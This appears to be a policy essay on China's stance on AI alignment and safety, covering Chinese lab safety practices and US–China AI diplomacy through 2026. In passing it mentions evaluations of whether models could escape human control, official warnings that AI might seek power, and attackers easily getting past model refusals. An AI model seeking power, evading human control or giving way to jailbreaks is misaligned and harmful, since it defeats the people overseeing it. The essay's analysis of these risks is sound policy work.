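The closest official equivalent of the advocates' argument is Xi's maxim that security is the precondition for development and development is the guarantee of security. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, similarly combines support for AI research and stronger safety supervision in one article. This resembles Mowshowitz's claim that people will use AI more if they can trust it, but is quite different from the claim that alignment research produces more capable models.

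Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should rise together, like a diagonal line on a graph. He complained in 2024 that safety was far behind because it received much less investment. If safety work had reliably improved capability enough to justify the expense, Chinese companies would have had a good reason to close that gap on their own.

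Chinese officials seem increasingly concerned about losing control of AI. Thorbecke reports that version 3.0 of Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control, and that officials plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. The change is partly in emphasis, since the first version, in 2024, already warned that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans.

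### The $8.2 billion fund

Rosenblatt and Berg's figure for the National AI Industry Investment Fund is correct. According to China's company registry, the fund was set up in Shanghai on January 17, 2025, with 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). Its two founding partners were a Shanghai fund manager and the third phase of the "Big Fund", which the state uses to build up the chip industry. It is registered for equity investment, investment management and asset management.

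The fund exists to buy shares in companies, and nothing in its registered purpose sets money aside for alignment research. A company that receives an investment may spend some of it on alignment, as most AI developers do, but the same is true of any investment in an American developer. Citing the whole $8.2 billion as evidence of Chinese interest in alignment is as misleading as counting an American chip subsidy as safety funding. As an illustration, if 1 percent of the fund went to alignment work, that would be $82 million over the fund's lifetime.

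There is no reliable total for Chinese spending on alignment. An estimate would face the same problem of definition as in the United States, and it would be further complicated because developers must spend money on controlling political content whether or not they care about other risks.

Publications are easier to find. SAVeR², the method for reducing the safety tax, is one Chinese example. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early signs of abilities that could let a system escape human control. China clearly has capable alignment researchers. But the Shanghai laboratory was testing for dangerous abilities, and SAVeR² only limits the loss of capability, so neither project suggests that the researchers expect safety work to put China ahead.

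### What the laboratories do

Until recently, Chinese developers published little about safety. In her column, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She argues that this is changing and gives an example from each of five large companies. The table's last column is an inference about what each step does to the model or its release.

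| Company | Safety step | Likely effect on capability or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | An 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of severe risks | Some extra work around release |
| DeepSeek | An outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | None on the model itself |
| Moonshot | Reduced cyber capabilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Less able at hacking tasks |
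| Z.ai | Security reviews before a staged release of GLM-5.3's weights | A later full release |
| Alibaba | New guardrails, with its more powerful version kept closed | Fewer people can use or modify the best model |

None of these steps makes a model more capable, and Moonshot deliberately made its model less capable in one area, which is an alignment tax. The tax doesn't seem to have been large, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked close to the best American models. The tradeoff may also have been worthwhile, because attackers easily got past the model's refusals, and a model that lacks a dangerous skill is safer than one that has it but refuses to use it.

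Thorbecke's examples are encouraging, but they are few and recent. Most concern what companies say about their own products, and a company that commissions an assessment can usually choose its scope. DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows why this matters. DeepSeek had the model assessed for loss of control, but in FAR.AI's tests it complied with nearly every attempt by low-skilled attackers. The best outside evidence of improvement is still CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

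Thorbecke thinks China's new interest in safety weakens the American argument that the US can't slow down because China won't. It does weaken the cruder form of that argument, which assumes that Chinese companies take no precautions. But a company can publish a long safety report and still train its next model at full speed, and nothing in her column suggests that any Chinese developer has agreed to train more slowly.

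### Reasons to hurry and reasons for caution

The chip shortage makes Chinese developers less likely to run alignment experiments. Suppose an experiment needs half a unit of compute. It would use 0.5 percent of the supply of an American company with 100 units, but 5 percent of the supply of a Chinese company with ten. The shortage also encourages copying, because a company that copies doesn't have to run its own experiments.

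Beijing has nevertheless been willing to go without some chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, describing "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under license. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. If Chinese leaders expected superintelligence by 2028 and thought it would decide everything, they would want every good chip they could get, even if buying them hurt domestic manufacturers. However, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November, so the low orders are only modest evidence that Beijing is patient.

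Official targets also emphasize use more than capability. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70 percent penetration of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government with these goals should care about reliability, because hospitals and factories won't keep using systems that fail. It has less reason to care whether a Chinese laboratory reaches a new capability a few months before an American one.

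Open-weight releases help with adoption, especially abroad. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, ahead of the American share, and that developers had built more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and anyone can retrain it to remove the refusals. This should make testing before release more valuable, but developers have only a weak incentive to do it, because most of the harm from a dangerous open model would fall on people who never paid them. Z.ai's staged release and Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed suggest that some companies now take the problem seriously, although keeping a model closed also protects its revenue.

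The Communist Party has its own reason for caution. Thorbecke points out that Chinese officials may dismiss existential risk as American fearmongering and still not want autonomous machines that threaten the party's grip on power. They would have this motive even if alignment research did not speed up capability. The drawback for everyone else is that a system that reliably obeyed the party would fully resolve its concern.

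### Whether China is a fast follower

Many Americans describe China as a fast follower, a country that lets others develop new capabilities first and then copies and deploys them cheaply. This description matters for the race because a fast follower would respond to an American alignment breakthrough by copying it rather than starting a crash program, and would slow down when the United States did.

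Much evidence supports this reading. The best Chinese models have stayed roughly six months behind, Chinese companies have openly adopted American methods, and the government's targets concern the use of AI. But the leading companies don't describe themselves as followers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that Chinese AI could not follow forever and that the real gap was between originality and imitation. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, months after the company announced it would spend 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure. Thorbecke quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who thinks recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to be safe. Someone who expected to copy others' systems indefinitely would have less reason to worry about that. Chinese developers have also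 produced original work that spread abroad, such as DeepSeek's GRPO.

The Chinese government, then, fits the fast-follower description fairly well, but Chinese companies fit it much less. It is also hard to tell whether a company trails by choice or because it lacks chips, until it gets them. American policymakers would be unwise to assume that Chinese restraint would last through a large increase in compute, or a decision by Xi that superintelligence was close.

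### Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposal

In his September essay, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down and Washington to tighten its chip controls on China, which made the essay easy for Beijing to criticize. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei wrote it as a company's chief executive and the White House had not adopted it. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

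The state-owned Global Times also suggested a commercial motive. It noted that the essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and that the company had committed to enormous purchases of computing power. One analyst said American companies wanted to move "from racers to rule-setters", and another said audits and testing requirements would burden newcomers more than leaders. American critics made much the same objections. Every analyst in the article reaches the same conclusion, as we would expect from a state newspaper, but the objections could still be right.

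The most serious complaint is strategic. A country that accepted both a common speed limit and tighter chip controls would be agreeing to stay six months behind, with less chance of catching up later. Amodei wants to use the American lead for safety work, but that lead is what makes the offer unattractive to Beijing. His plan therefore depends on China being far enough behind to give the United States time, and also willing to sign an agreement that keeps it behind.

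The foreign ministry was milder than the commerce ministry. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but called for all countries to develop AI for good. Two weeks later, in remarks carried by Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he said the United Nations should be central to AI governance and that China would keep talking to the United States. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, also wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Neither man offered to slow Chinese development. They rejected rules designed in San Francisco to protect an American lead, but left room for other rules.

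### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks moved faster under Trump, who met Xi three times in seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Summit in Beijing | Discussion of guardrails and of keeping powerful models from non-state attackers |
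| September | Trade talks in New York | A first AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| September 23–25 | Xi's state visit to Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 19 | Meeting in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent |
| Mid-December | G20 summit in Miami | Fourth meeting planned |

The May discussions concerned the use of AI by criminals and terrorists, a danger both governments can discuss without embarrassment. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices against such use. Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of that lead.

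If Bessent is right, a longer lead should make China more willing to talk. Beijing has since kept negotiating through a year of tighter controls, which partly supports this. But the controls were also a subject of the negotiations. Fudan University, in its account of the May summit, put export controls on advanced chips first among the issues. China may have negotiated to get chips, to reduce risk, or because Xi wanted a successful state visit, and we can't tell which from its attendance.

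The September dialogue grew out of trade policy. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that the delegations were led by Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who both mainly handle economic matters. It helped that the two men already met regularly, but AI safety now shared an agenda with tariffs, and either side could trade one for the other.

At the White House a few days later, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh of eight. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which could matter as much as the AI items. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, though analysts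 thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The two governments used different terms in describing the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. The American term is therefore poor evidence that either leader expects machines far beyond human ability.

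### What followed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations before the November meeting by saying that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In a fuller version of his remarks, in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he specified methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods would have contributed meaningfully to safety while barely reducing the American lead.

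The outcome was less technical. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version covers much less, because most military decisions are not major operations. The Chinese readout, as Thorbecke quotes it, says only that the countries should communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". The evidence for the military commitment therefore comes mainly from an American official. Thorbecke called the commitment the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

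Trump told reporters that some joint guardrails were necessary. In the same city, he rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both positions are consistent with preferring small bilateral deals that don't restrict American companies.

The two countries continued to compete even as their presidents met on November 19, the day the new American rule on chips in overseas data centers took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship. Bessent insisted that the military understanding would survive the competition, and he may be right, because it requires neither country to give up anything it had planned.

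### What either side could verify

None of the published agreements provides for inspections. The incident channel doesn't need them, because it depends on each government choosing to report. It could be useful, since a prompt message from Beijing or Washington might settle who was to blame, a question that divided players in RAND's robot insurgency exercises. But a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim disclosed it, which would be a long delay if the victim were a Chinese power company. The governments also haven't said which incidents would count.

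The military understanding is much harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can remove the human approval step from a weapon without changing anything they could see. Human approval can also become a formality. If an AI system proposed 1,000 targets a day and officers working in shifts around the clock approved them one at a time, each target would get about 86 seconds. Both governments could comply with the understanding while software made nearly every decision.

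Open-weight models offer an unusual opportunity for verification because evaluators can run them on their own machines. American evaluators have tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models this way without needing Beijing's permission. Chinese evaluators can't do the same with Claude, whose weights are closed. As Chinese companies withhold more of their best models, American evaluators will lose some of this access. Exchanging testing methods would partly replace it, if each government trusted the other to run the tests honestly.

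A limit on training would require far more, because each side would have to know where the other's advanced chips were and roughly what they were doing. Chips that report their location are one of the few practical methods, but Beijing has already shown that it is suspicious of them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. China might accept tracking that both countries designed and applied equally, but it has no reason to accept a system that the United States also uses to enforce export controls. American companies would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors in their data centers.

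The chips that would make a pause verifiable are therefore also the subject of a dispute over who may buy them. If the United States wanted a pause, it might have to relax some export controls in return for inspections, which would directly shrink its lead. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange, and the plans announced for the Miami meeting concern tariffs.
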